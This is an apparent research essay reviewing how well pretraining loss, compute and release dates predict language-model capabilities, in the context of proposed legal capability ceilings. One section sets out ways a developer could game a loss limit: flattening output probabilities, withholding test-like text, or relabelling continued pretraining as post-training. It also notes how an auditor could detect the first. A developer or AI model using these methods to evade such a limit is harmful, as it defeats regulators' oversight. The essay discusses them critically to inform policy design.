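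On 30 November, thezvi was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their pretraining losses. He suggested that Anthropic might be silent for legal reasons, because it had recently listed its shares and any disclosure during its quiet period, which ran until 14 December, could cause trouble under securities law. He did not mind if the first figures were not comparable between companies, because changes in each company's losses over time would already be informative.

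*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation to pace frontier AI development. Under his proposal, a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei doesn't propose values for them either.

### Changing the number without changing the model

Developers have spent years trying to lower pretraining loss, but a limit would give them a reason to raise it, or at least to report a higher one. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could surely increase perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

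The crudest method is to make the model's predictions less confident. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two tokens, gives its top choice a probability of 90%, and is right 90% of the time. Its average loss is 0.33. If the developer adjusts the output so that the top choice gets only 75%, the loss rises to 0.40, an increase almost as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The adjustment doesn't change which token is the top choice, and the developer can reverse it at any time. An auditor with access to the probabilities could detect the adjustment by rescaling them and checking whether the loss falls.

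A developer who left text resembling the test set out of the training data would be harder to catch. The model would predict OpenAI's style of code a little worse but might write other code just as well. Secret test text from many fields would help, because a developer who raised the loss on all of them would probably have to build a worse model. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that deliberately spoiling the result on a known dataset would be easy.

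A developer could also stop pretraining just above the loss limit, then keep training on similar text and call it post-training. A rule could require measuring the loss after every stage, but fine-tuning a model to answer questions can make it worse at predicting ordinary text, so the finished model may have learned more than its loss suggests.

Stein-Perlman raises another objection, which applies even if every developer reports honestly. Researchers can keep finding better training methods while a limit holds, and the first large run after it lifts will use all of them together. A forecaster would then have to predict the loss of a model that combines many methods nobody has tried at full scale. If gw is right about OpenAI, something similar happened in early 2026, when two years of delayed improvements arrived at once.

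## Whether the jumps remain under finer metrics

Anyone who sets a loss limit still has to guess which abilities a model will have at a given loss. The guess is easier if scores that are flat under a coarse metric rise gradually under a finer one. This happens on some tasks, but scores on others stay flat even under the finer metric.

### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues compared models at equal pretraining loss instead of equal size or compute. They trained three models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested a checkpoint on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each on at most 500 billion tokens. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. When they plotted the three large models' scores against compute instead,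 the curves differed on most benchmarks.

On eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, scores rose as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. These four were two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the similar Chinese C-Eval, and two sets of school mathematics problems that require a written solution, GSM8K and its Chinese translation. Their shared threshold is striking given the difference in format. Du and colleagues suspect that these four tests are harder than the other eight.

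Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability of the right answer stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions, so this need not be the hidden progress that the metric explanation predicts. The score here is the sum of the squared errors on all four options, and lower is better. A model that always answers A with certainty scores 1.5 on average, and a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Before the threshold, their models did no better than 0.75.

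Du and colleagues use the same point against the 2023 *Mirage* paper, in which jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. By their calculation, only the largest model in that test beat uniform guessing, so most of the smooth curve lay in a range where the models did no better than chance. But they had to guess how the paper scaled its scores, so this is suggestive at best.

They graded GSM8K only by exact match and did not try a continuous metric, so the original objection could still apply to half of the benchmarks with a threshold. The power law that Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted to GSM8K suggests that a finer measure would show earlier progress there. The multiple-choice result has more support, because *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) also reports jumps on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, under both continuous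 and discontinuous metrics.

A forecaster who knows the loss threshold below which models beat chance can estimate the model size needed to reach it. Suppose the threshold is 2.2, the loss has a floor of 1.8, and each tenfold increase in parameters halves the gap between the loss and the floor. If a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.6, a model with 10 billion will have a loss of 2.2, and larger models should start to beat chance. An error of 0.04 in the predicted loss would change the estimated size by only 30% to 40%.

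But the forecaster can learn the threshold only from a model that has already crossed it. Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models all scored close to chance on the four benchmarks, so a developer with only those models could not have known that scores would start to rise at a loss of 2.2. Du and colleagues define emergent abilities by loss instead of model size, but still say that nobody can predict them merely by extrapolating the scores of weaker models. The threshold also shows only where the score starts to rise, and most capability ceilings would be well above chance.

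The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' data and tokenizer, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's losses. Du and colleagues confirmed that models with equal loss score roughly the same in two open families, LLaMA and Pythia, but they could not look for the threshold in either. The largest Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints. The evidence for the threshold therefore comes from three training runs on one mixture of data. Fine-tuning can also move the threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuning models on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, moved the jump so far that every checkpoint was already past it.

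### Where the link to compute breaks

Rylan Schaeffer, who led the *Mirage* paper, found a year later that a smoother metric is not enough. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) tested five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely the score followed training compute at each step of the grading.

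Grading starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. At this step, the correlation between score and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the science questions in ARC Challenge. Converting the log-probability into an ordinary probability does not change how the models rank. The tester then divides the right option's probability by the total for all the listed options to get its share. After this step, the correlation was above 0.75 for only 40% of questions. Converting the shares into a Brier score made little difference, and converting them into right-or-wrong grades weakened the correlation further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

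The link to compute breaks down when the calculation includes the probabilities of the wrong options. Larger models usually give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, but the size of the increase varies enormously between questions.

| Model | Right option | Wrong option B | Wrong option C | Right option's share | Grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 1 | 0.38 |
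| Medium | 4% | 5% | 1% | 40% | 0 | 0.62 |
| Large | 8% | 6% | 2% | 50% | 1 | 0.41 |

The right option's probability doubles from each model to the next, which is the kind of trend a forecaster hopes for. But the small model answers correctly, the medium model answers incorrectly, and the large model answers correctly again, while the Brier score gets worse before it improves. If the medium model had given each wrong option 3%, the right option's share would still have been 40%, but the model would have chosen it.

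Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over a whole test. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the grade changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, and average probabilities don't show how often that happens. This argument may be too pessimistic about whole benchmarks, since Bhagia and colleagues' S-curves predicted accuracy well from the actual loss on the right answer alone. Averaging over many questions seems to recover much of the lost predictability, at least for models trained in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues measured correlations and did not try to forecast the performance of a held-out model. They suggest fitting a separate trend to each wrong option of each question, but leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends accurately.

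Their result helps explain why the two camps disagree about tests like MMLU. The probability a model gives the right answer can rise smoothly while the model gets no better at telling that answer from the wrong ones. Du and colleagues cite a study in which models gave higher probability to right and wrong options alike, and the probabilities diverged only at the end of training. A plot of the right answer's probability will show steady progress, but a capability ceiling concerns the model's ability to choose that answer over the others.

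### Identical runs that end in two groups

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds. In the main experiment, they trained 200 copies of each model size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

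At many sizes, the copies trained from different seeds fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. More copies succeeded as the models grew, so the average score rose fairly gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. Researchers usually train one model per size, so they would have seen either a sudden jump or a steady climb depending on the seeds.

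The results still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so exact match did not cause the split. They also found a real threshold before the visible jump. Some copies first succeeded when models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, although most copies of those sizes still failed. Someone who trained a single model at one of these sizes would probably have concluded it was too small to learn the task.

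In a second task, counting upwards from one number to another, the average score fell and then rose as the models became wider. It fell because fewer copies succeeded at some widths, even though the successful copies kept improving. Some of the U-shaped curves in larger models may have the same cause.

To test a language model without 80 full training runs, Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and reset its final layers to random values 80 times. They trained each copy further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly every copy scored about 0% because it did not give a valid answer. At 10%, some copies still scored about 0% while others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. At the 10% mixture, the loss on the MMLU answers also formed distinct groups, but the training loss formed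 a single smooth peak. A limit on training loss could therefore fail to separate a model that has the ability from one that lacks it.

The MMLU experiment is weaker evidence than the addition one. Guessing alone scores 25%, so many of the copies in the upper group may have learned only to choose one of the options. Repairing a damaged model is also different from training one from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues found in an experiment on English grammar that larger models do not always have more certain outcomes. To turn "the dog that can't bark can run" into a question, a model should move the main-clause "can" to the front, but it may learn to move the first auxiliary verb instead. Most three-layer copies applied the right rule about 70% of the time, while most six-layer copies applied it every time but some never did.

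When runs split like this, a forecaster can only give the probability that a single run will have the ability. Suppose a successful run scores 80 and a failed one scores 5.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | Most likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 12.5 | 5 |
| Second | 30% | 27.5 | 5 |
| Third | 60% | 50 | 80 |
| Largest | 90% | 72.5 | 80 |

At the third size, a forecast of 50 is correct as an average, but no run will score 50. Adding a safety margin by lowering the ceiling from 75 to 55 would not help either, because the chance of crossing is 60% for any ceiling from 10 to 75. Modeling the forecast errors as a bell curve would give the wrong chance of crossing for nearly any ceiling.

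A developer could estimate the chance that a small model learns the ability by training many copies. If 10% of runs succeed, a single copy will probably lack the ability, but 20 copies will include at least one success about 88% of the time. The developer would still have to extrapolate the success rate to a size at which it can afford only one run.

Nobody has trained enough copies of a frontier model to test whether its abilities split in this way. Zhao and colleagues suggest that abilities compete for space in small models, and that a sufficiently large model may learn them all. If so, the outcome is most uncertain for abilities that models have only just become able to learn, which are also the ones a capability ceiling is most likely to concern.

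### A failure at the last step

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) tested 20 models on 100 multi-step questions. Half the questions give a Korean holiday and a remark about a birthday, and ask for a date, usually in the lunar calendar. The other half give clues about age and ask for a person's zodiac animal. GPT-4o compared each answer with a worked solution and identified the first wrong step.

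Models trained with little compute scored almost zero, and scores rose sharply once compute passed a threshold. Son and colleagues put this threshold at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but that appears to be a mistake. By their own formula, Qwen2.5-14B, the first model after the jump, was trained with about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Son and colleagues fitted straight lines to the weaker models' scores at each step and used them to predict the scores of the five best models. The predictions were good at every intermediate step and failed only at the last. The last step of the zodiac questions is a simple division, so they suspect that errors had accumulated over the steps, much as in the p^10 argument, and that the stronger models had not gained a new ability.

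The failed prediction is weak evidence for this. Most of the weaker models scored zero on the final answer, and a line fitted to mostly zero scores will predict a score near zero whatever the cause. The step-by-step results are more useful, because they show how often a model finished correctly after getting everything else right.

| Model | Date questions right up to the last step | Finished correctly | Zodiac questions right up to the last step | Finished correctly |
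|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14 | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

On the zodiac questions, larger Qwen models were better at the last step, which fits Son and colleagues' explanation reasonably well, but the date questions do not fit it. When the four Qwen models reached the last step of a date question without a mistake, they finished correctly only 4 of 55 times, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o did so 30 of 40 times. Accumulated errors can't explain this gap, because these answers had no earlier errors. In Son and colleagues' examples, the last step is to convert an ordinary date to the lunar calendar, which the Qwen models mostly could not do.

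This does not prove that the ability appears suddenly with scale. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o come from other developers and may have seen more lunar dates in training. The grading is also all-or-nothing, so it would miss answers getting closer to the right day. Testers could check for gradual improvement by giving every model the correct ordinary date, asking only for the conversion, and counting how many days off the answer is.

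### Telling the remaining jumps apart

The choice of metric explains the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic and probably many others on tasks with long answers and exact-match grading. It does not explain why models trained with different seeds split into two groups on addition, since the split remains under a continuous loss. It also doesn't explain the flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval, unless a finer measure that Du and colleagues did not try would show a slope. It may or may not explain the results on GSM8K and the lunar dates. Lourie and colleagues conclude that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it, but they rely on Du and Zhao rather than new tests.

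The answer format might explain some of the MMLU result. Bhagia and colleagues found that small models cannot use answer letters, and a model that can't connect letters to options will score 25% even on questions it could answer in another format. However, Du and colleagues used a similar format for the reading-comprehension test RACE, and their models improved on it from the start.

A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training 20 copies of Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model with different seeds and testing each copy's checkpoints. On MMLU, testers would record the probability the model assigns to each option, once using answer letters and once using the full answer text. On GSM8K, they would sample each problem thousands of times, as Hu and colleagues did with other tests.

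If MMLU scores rise from the start with full-text answers, the multiple-choice format caused the flat stretch. If GSM8K success rates rise smoothly from tiny values, exact-match scoring and too few attempts caused the jump. If all 20 copies rise above chance at a loss near 2.2 under every measure, the threshold is real and forecasters can use it for other models trained on the same data. If the copies rise above chance at very different losses, forecasters can give only a probability. Du and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 256 A100 chips for 8 days. Training 20 copies would take the same chip time as their single 32-billion-parameter model, which used 2,048 chips for 20 days.

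## How well smaller and earlier models have predicted later ones

A developer can try to predict what its next model will be able to do by training small models for the purpose, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, or by studying models that it and its competitors have already released. Researchers have tested both approaches on models they had not used to fit their predictions, and the errors suggest how wide a safety margin would have to be.

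### How many tasks follow a simple trend

The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 did well on tests that the developers themselves had picked. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often a forecaster can expect a clear trend. They took results from Gadre and colleagues, who had recorded the loss of a range of models and their scores on 46 tasks, and checked how closely the scores on each task followed the formula

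score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants for the task. When the formula holds, a plot of the score against e^(c × loss) is a straight line, which is easy to extend.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved this way. On the other 28, as the loss improved, scores got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or stayed flat and then jumped.

Several later papers cite the 39% as evidence that forecasts of task scores are unreliable, but that figure probably overstates the problem. Lourie and colleagues count an S-curve as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, yet Meta and the Allen Institute have extrapolated S-curves with some success. Some of the noisy tasks may only need more questions. The percentage also depends on which 46 tasks Gadre and colleagues chose.

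A more worrying problem for forecasters is how easily a trend changes with the setup. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections of text. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. When they measured loss on source code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the models trained on RedPajama looked better under one measure of loss and worse under the other. Anyone setting a loss limit would face the same problem when choosing the text on which to measure loss.

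Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre's results with those of a second group that had used ten of the same tasks and some of the same training data. The results differed on three of the ten tasks. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in the second group's, possibly because the two groups offered different numbers of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's results but none in the second group's, whose models covered too narrow a range of loss. Both groups found an upward trend on MMLU, but its shape and noisiness differed greatly. A developer therefore has to confirm a published trend with its own models before relying on it.

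### Fitting scores directly to compute

In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple gave a much more optimistic account. They ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

−log(score) = A / C^α

where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each test. On multiple-choice tests they first removed the part of the score that comes from guessing.

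Suppose a model scores 40% on a test with four options per question. Random guessing would score 25% on average, so the score corrected for guessing is (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%, and its negative natural logarithm is 1.61. If ten times the compute multiplies this value by 0.7, it falls to 1.13, which corresponds to a corrected score of 32% and a test score of 49%.

To check the method, they fitted the curves to models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of larger models on twelve tests. The tests covered school science, common sense, general knowledge, predicting the last word of a passage, mathematics and programming. The predictions were off by 2.0 points on average.

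| Test | Average error, in points | Error as a share of the true score |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science questions) | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 9.7% |

The small error on ARC Challenge is remarkable because the Allen Institute's ladder of small models did worst on that test. But the Apple team extrapolated over a much shorter range. Its largest model used 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, while the Allen Institute's two targets used roughly 80 and 190 times as much as the largest model in its ladder. Apple's largest model also used about a thousandth of Llama 3's compute.

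A short extrapolation may still be useful to a frontier developer, because its last model may have used a tenth of the compute planned for the next one. But the developer would have to train the new model by the same method as the old one, which developers rarely do.

### Whether the two papers contradict each other

The findings of Krajewski and colleagues at Apple mostly don't conflict with those of Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues used one architecture, one training recipe and, for their main results, one mixture of data. They chose twelve popular tests and left out runs that scored close to chance. Lourie and colleagues examined a broader set of tasks, including some from BIG-Bench, and models trained on different data. None of the three tests that behaved differently between setups is among the twelve that Krajewski and colleagues used.

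Apple's own results also depended on the training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models only on C4, which contains little code or mathematics, the models did no better than chance on those subjects. The models still scored more than 10 points above chance on eight of the twelve tests, and the formula fitted those scores well. Krajewski and colleagues accept that forecasts become reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task, and that results on collections like BIG-Bench may still show sudden jumps or reversals.

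The two papers differ on whether to use loss as an intermediate step. In Apple's comparison, forecasts that first predicted the loss on the answers were off by an average of 4.4 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct forecast. This supports the direct method on tests where small models already score well.

Dangerous abilities, which small models mostly lack, probably have more in common with Lourie's 28 irregular tasks than with Apple's twelve.

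### Forecasts that wait for the run to begin

Some of the smallest published errors come from methods that need data from the first part of the run being predicted. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast the scores of language models. They had it learn the usual shape of score curves from 144 finished training runs, rather than choosing a formula for the curve. The runs covered six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks.

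NeuNeu predicts a model's scores over the last 80% of a training run from the model's scores over the first 20% and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 pieces of text. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve fitted to the loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the S-curve the true later loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network that took the earlier scores as input. The detailed probabilities accounted for the rest, and the average loss did not help. NeuNeu was also more accurate than the S-curve on model families that were not in its training data, including one with models of up to 12 billion parameters. The S-curve's error on these new families was about four times its error on the families it had been fitted to.

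An error of 2 points is less impressive given how little scores varied in these experiments. On MMLU, NeuNeu's error was 2.0 points, while always guessing the average score from the training runs would have given an error of 3.9. All the tasks were also classification tasks, in which the model picks an answer rather than writing a program or carrying out a plan.

Unlike most scaling laws, NeuNeu predicts a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time. In tests, the range contained it 77.6% of the time. A forecaster could turn this range into a probability of crossing a capability ceiling, although the tests covered familiar tasks and mostly small models.

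*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes another method for predicting a model's later scores from earlier in the same training run. The researchers show the model an expert's solution and record how well it predicts each token, for instance whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely choices. The model doesn't have to solve anything itself, so even a weak one gives a measurable result. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they fitted curves to data from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted its scores on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute.

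| Forecast | How much more compute the target used | Average or typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's forecast for Llama 3 | 3,800 times | Slightly too low, on one test |
| The Allen Institute's ladder | About 80 and 190 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points, on eight tests |
| Proxy metrics, within one run | 18 times | 2.4 points, on ten tests |
| Apple's direct fit | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points, on twelve tests |
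| NeuNeu, within each run | Up to 5 times | 2.0 points, on 66 tasks |

The tests and models differ too much for a strict comparison, but no study in the table has shown an error as small as 2 points over a hundredfold increase in compute. The two methods that work within a training run can't help a developer decide whether to start it, though they could support a decision to stop early, because the developer has used only about 6% of the compute by step 80,000.

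### Ranking models and predicting their scores

Developers usually run small experiments to choose between designs, and much of the research measures how often those experiments pick the design that is better at larger scale. DataDecide, which Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025, is the standard test for choosing training data. It consists of models trained on 25 datasets, at sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. A prediction method is scored by how often it uses the small models to rank a pair of datasets in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models do. Random guessing would get half the pairs right.

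*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that the best of the expert-solution measures ranked over 85% of the dataset pairs correctly using a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Ranking the datasets by the small models' test scores took more than a tenth of the large model's compute to be as accurate. The same approach also worked on 18 finished models of up to 70 billion parameters. A combination of the measures ranked them on hard reasoning tests with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be the correct order and 0 no relation. Ranking them by loss on web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. Because these models had gone through different kinds of post-training, the poor result for loss isn't direct evidence against a limit on pretraining loss, but it is a reason not to apply such a limit to finished models.

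These results are impressive, but predicting whether a model will cross a capability ceiling requires estimating its score accurately, not just ranking it against other models. Suppose a forecaster predicts scores of 52, 47 and 45 for three designs, and the finished models score 78, 71 and 70. The forecaster ranked the designs correctly. But if the ceiling is 65, the forecaster would have approved three designs that went on to cross it.

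A ranking could help if an existing model were exactly at the ceiling, because the forecaster would then only have to predict whether the new model would be better. The comparison would have to be reliable, though. In predicting which of two training runs would end with the higher score, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curve.

Long extrapolations can make it uncertain which of two models will do better. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that differ in where they place a step called normalization. They trained over a thousand models of 4 million and 34 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to each version. The version that did worse at every tested size appeared to overtake the other at some larger size when the two laws could have different floors,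 but not when they were assumed to share one.

The loss floor is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are still far above it. Lourie and colleagues repeated one fit with several independent samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data and then spread apart, because the estimates of the floor varied widely. This matters little when forecasting loss at ten times more compute, but a forecast at a thousand times more would depend mostly on the estimated floor.

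### Learning from released models

Forecasters outside the large developers can't train ladders of models, but they can use other people's. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which combine results from many families of released models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, describe the method and build on it. In outline, it works as follows:

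1. The forecaster makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures most of the differences between models. Ruan and colleagues found that this one number accounts for about 80% of the variation, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. It serves as a measure of general capability.
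3. For each family of models, the forecaster fits a straight line that relates general capability to the logarithm of training compute.
4. An S-curve, fitted to all the families together, converts general capability into a score on the test of interest.

Suppose a model family's general capability is 1 at 10^22 FLOP and 2 at 10^23. The line predicts 3 at 10^24. If the S-curve gives scores of 5%, 18% and 50% for capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, the forecast for the 10^24 FLOP model is 50%. Another developer with better methods might already have reached a capability of 3 with 10^23 FLOP. Its models would lie on a different line but on the same S-curve, so their results would show how well a model with a capability of 3 scores on the test before the first developer had trained one.

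This is the method's main attraction. A developer whose own small models all score zero on a hacking test can look at stronger models from elsewhere to see where scores begin to rise. (Ruan and colleagues actually used the three most informative weighted sums, which makes the fit better but the picture more complicated.)

The method can't place a new family until somebody has tested a few of its members. Pimpale and colleagues also note that the line for an existing family leaves out improvements in training methods, so it will tend to underestimate later models. General performance is also easier to predict than any one ability. They cite Owen (2024), who could predict a model's combined BIG-Bench score from compute but not its scores on individual tasks. A capability ceiling nearly always concerns an individual task or a few related ones.

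### The best score at a given amount of compute

Most scaling laws predict how a typical model will perform. Someone enforcing a ceiling cares more about the best performance anyone could get from a model, because one well-tuned version is enough to cross it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this best performance in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected test results for about 5,000 post-trained models, tested more than 2,000 others themselves, and fitted an S-curve that 98% of models should score below at any given amount of pretraining compute.

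To fit such a curve, they penalize errors unequally. The penalty is 0.98 for a model that scores a point above the curve and 0.02 for one that scores a point below it. The curve therefore lies near the top of the data, as if a missed crossing were 49 times as bad as a false alarm of the same size. They ignore the top 2% because leaderboards contain too many odd results for the highest score to be reliable.

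On the curve, the edge at 10^24 FLOP is 83% on IFEval, a test of instruction following; 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems; and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A developer planning a training run of that size could expect that good post-training would probably reach these scores.

Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the S-curve to one period and checked it on the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 points of the intended 98%. Even a 2-point error can matter, because if the true share is 96%, twice as many models exceed the curve as intended. The curve also did better than a single fixed score for each test, which ignores compute, but by less than one might expect. The share of models covered was off by an average of 2.2 points for the curve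 and 3.6 for the fixed score.

Zhang and colleagues also checked each curve only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered, without extrapolating beyond it. This is sensible for predicting what a medium-sized model can do, but a frontier run will normally fall outside that range.

They also tested about 2,400 models that had never appeared on the leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. On most of the tests, the best of these models still scored below the old curves, as much as a year after the leaderboard had closed. This is probably the best evidence that compute limits what later methods can achieve.

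Mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the edge for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH does, it rose from 15% to 52%. Someone who set a 50% ceiling for mathematics at the earlier date would have expected a model of this size to stay well below it.

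It would be useful to know whether a dangerous ability is more like solving mathematics problems or recalling facts. Finding a new flaw in a program seems closer to solving a mathematics problem, so the edge for hacking may move quickly too. This is only a guess, because nobody has fitted such a curve for hacking.

### Dated forecasts for coding and research agents

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for agents, with dates attached. They first tested six methods on 38 released models, using either a model's release date or its training compute as the input. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from the input. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, either Ruan's general capability or a rating from Chatbot Arena, and used that to predict the score. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one,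 and it turns these choices into ratings like those in chess.

The models were sorted by release date into four groups, and each method was fitted to the earlier groups and tested on the best models in the next one.

| Intermediate measure | Typical error from compute | Typical error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
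| General capability | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date was a better predictor than compute with either intermediate measure. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that the date reflects both better methods and growing budgets. But a date can only predict the best model in the world at that time. If two companies finish training on the same day, one with a thousand times the compute of the other, the forecast is the same for both. A regulator can use the date to estimate roughly when somebody will reach a ceiling, but a developer needs another method to predict whether a particular run will.

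The errors are also large, even though the forecasts cover short periods, some only two months. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9.5 points, a developer who accepts a 5% chance of crossing the ceiling needs a forecast about 16 points below it.

For the agents, they used the method with Chatbot Arena ratings, because nearly every frontier model has one. Their "low-elicitation" forecast used results from 17 models given simple tools for running commands and editing files. Their "high-elicitation" forecast also used the best published results. For example, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple tools and 62% in the best published system.

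| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, low and high elicitation | Target score | Forecast date for the target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% and 87% | 90% | March 2026, with high elicitation | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% and 66% | 90% | December 2026, with high elicitation | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.73, low elicitation only | 1, the level of human experts | December 2026, with low elicitation | August 2025 to May 2033 |

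A fair check has to match the conditions of each forecast. The January 2026 figure of 87% is for the best published system, so it can be checked against a leaderboard. Checking the 54% figure would require running newer models with the same simple tools and 50-message limit. Comparing it with a developer's best announced score, which it was not meant to predict, would make the forecast look far too cautious.

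The forecast dates for the target scores are hard to prove wrong. None of the intervals ends before September 2027, so by late 2026 only an agent that reached a target before its interval began could have contradicted a forecast. The interval for RE-Bench covers almost eight years. That width is reasonable given that METR had supplied scores for only eight models, but it makes the forecast too imprecise for a developer to base a decision about a training run on it.

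In Apollo Research's summary of its paper *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), some of the researchers say they consider the forecasts too conservative. Almost all the models in the data came from a period when progress depended mainly on pretraining. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, had only just been released and contributed one result to the high-elicitation data. If later agents improved mainly through longer reasoning, a trend fitted to the older models would miss much of the gain.

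### How a change of method dates a forecast

Forecasts from compute go wrong when developers find a better training method. In the earlier example of Apple's formula, a model trained with ten times the compute was predicted to score 49%. If its developer also adopts a method that makes compute four times as effective, the model will score about 55%. That 6-point difference is three times Apple's average error, and the forecaster could not detect it from the old small models.

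Forecasts from dates go wrong when research speeds up, even if outsiders can see no change in the recipe. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to reach 90% on Cybench in 22 months. At twice the old rate of progress, agents would get there in 11 months, in January 2026, three months before the forecast's 95% interval begins. Pimpale and colleagues calculated that interval by repeatedly resampling the same past results, so it covers uncertainty about the old trend but not the chance that the trend would change.

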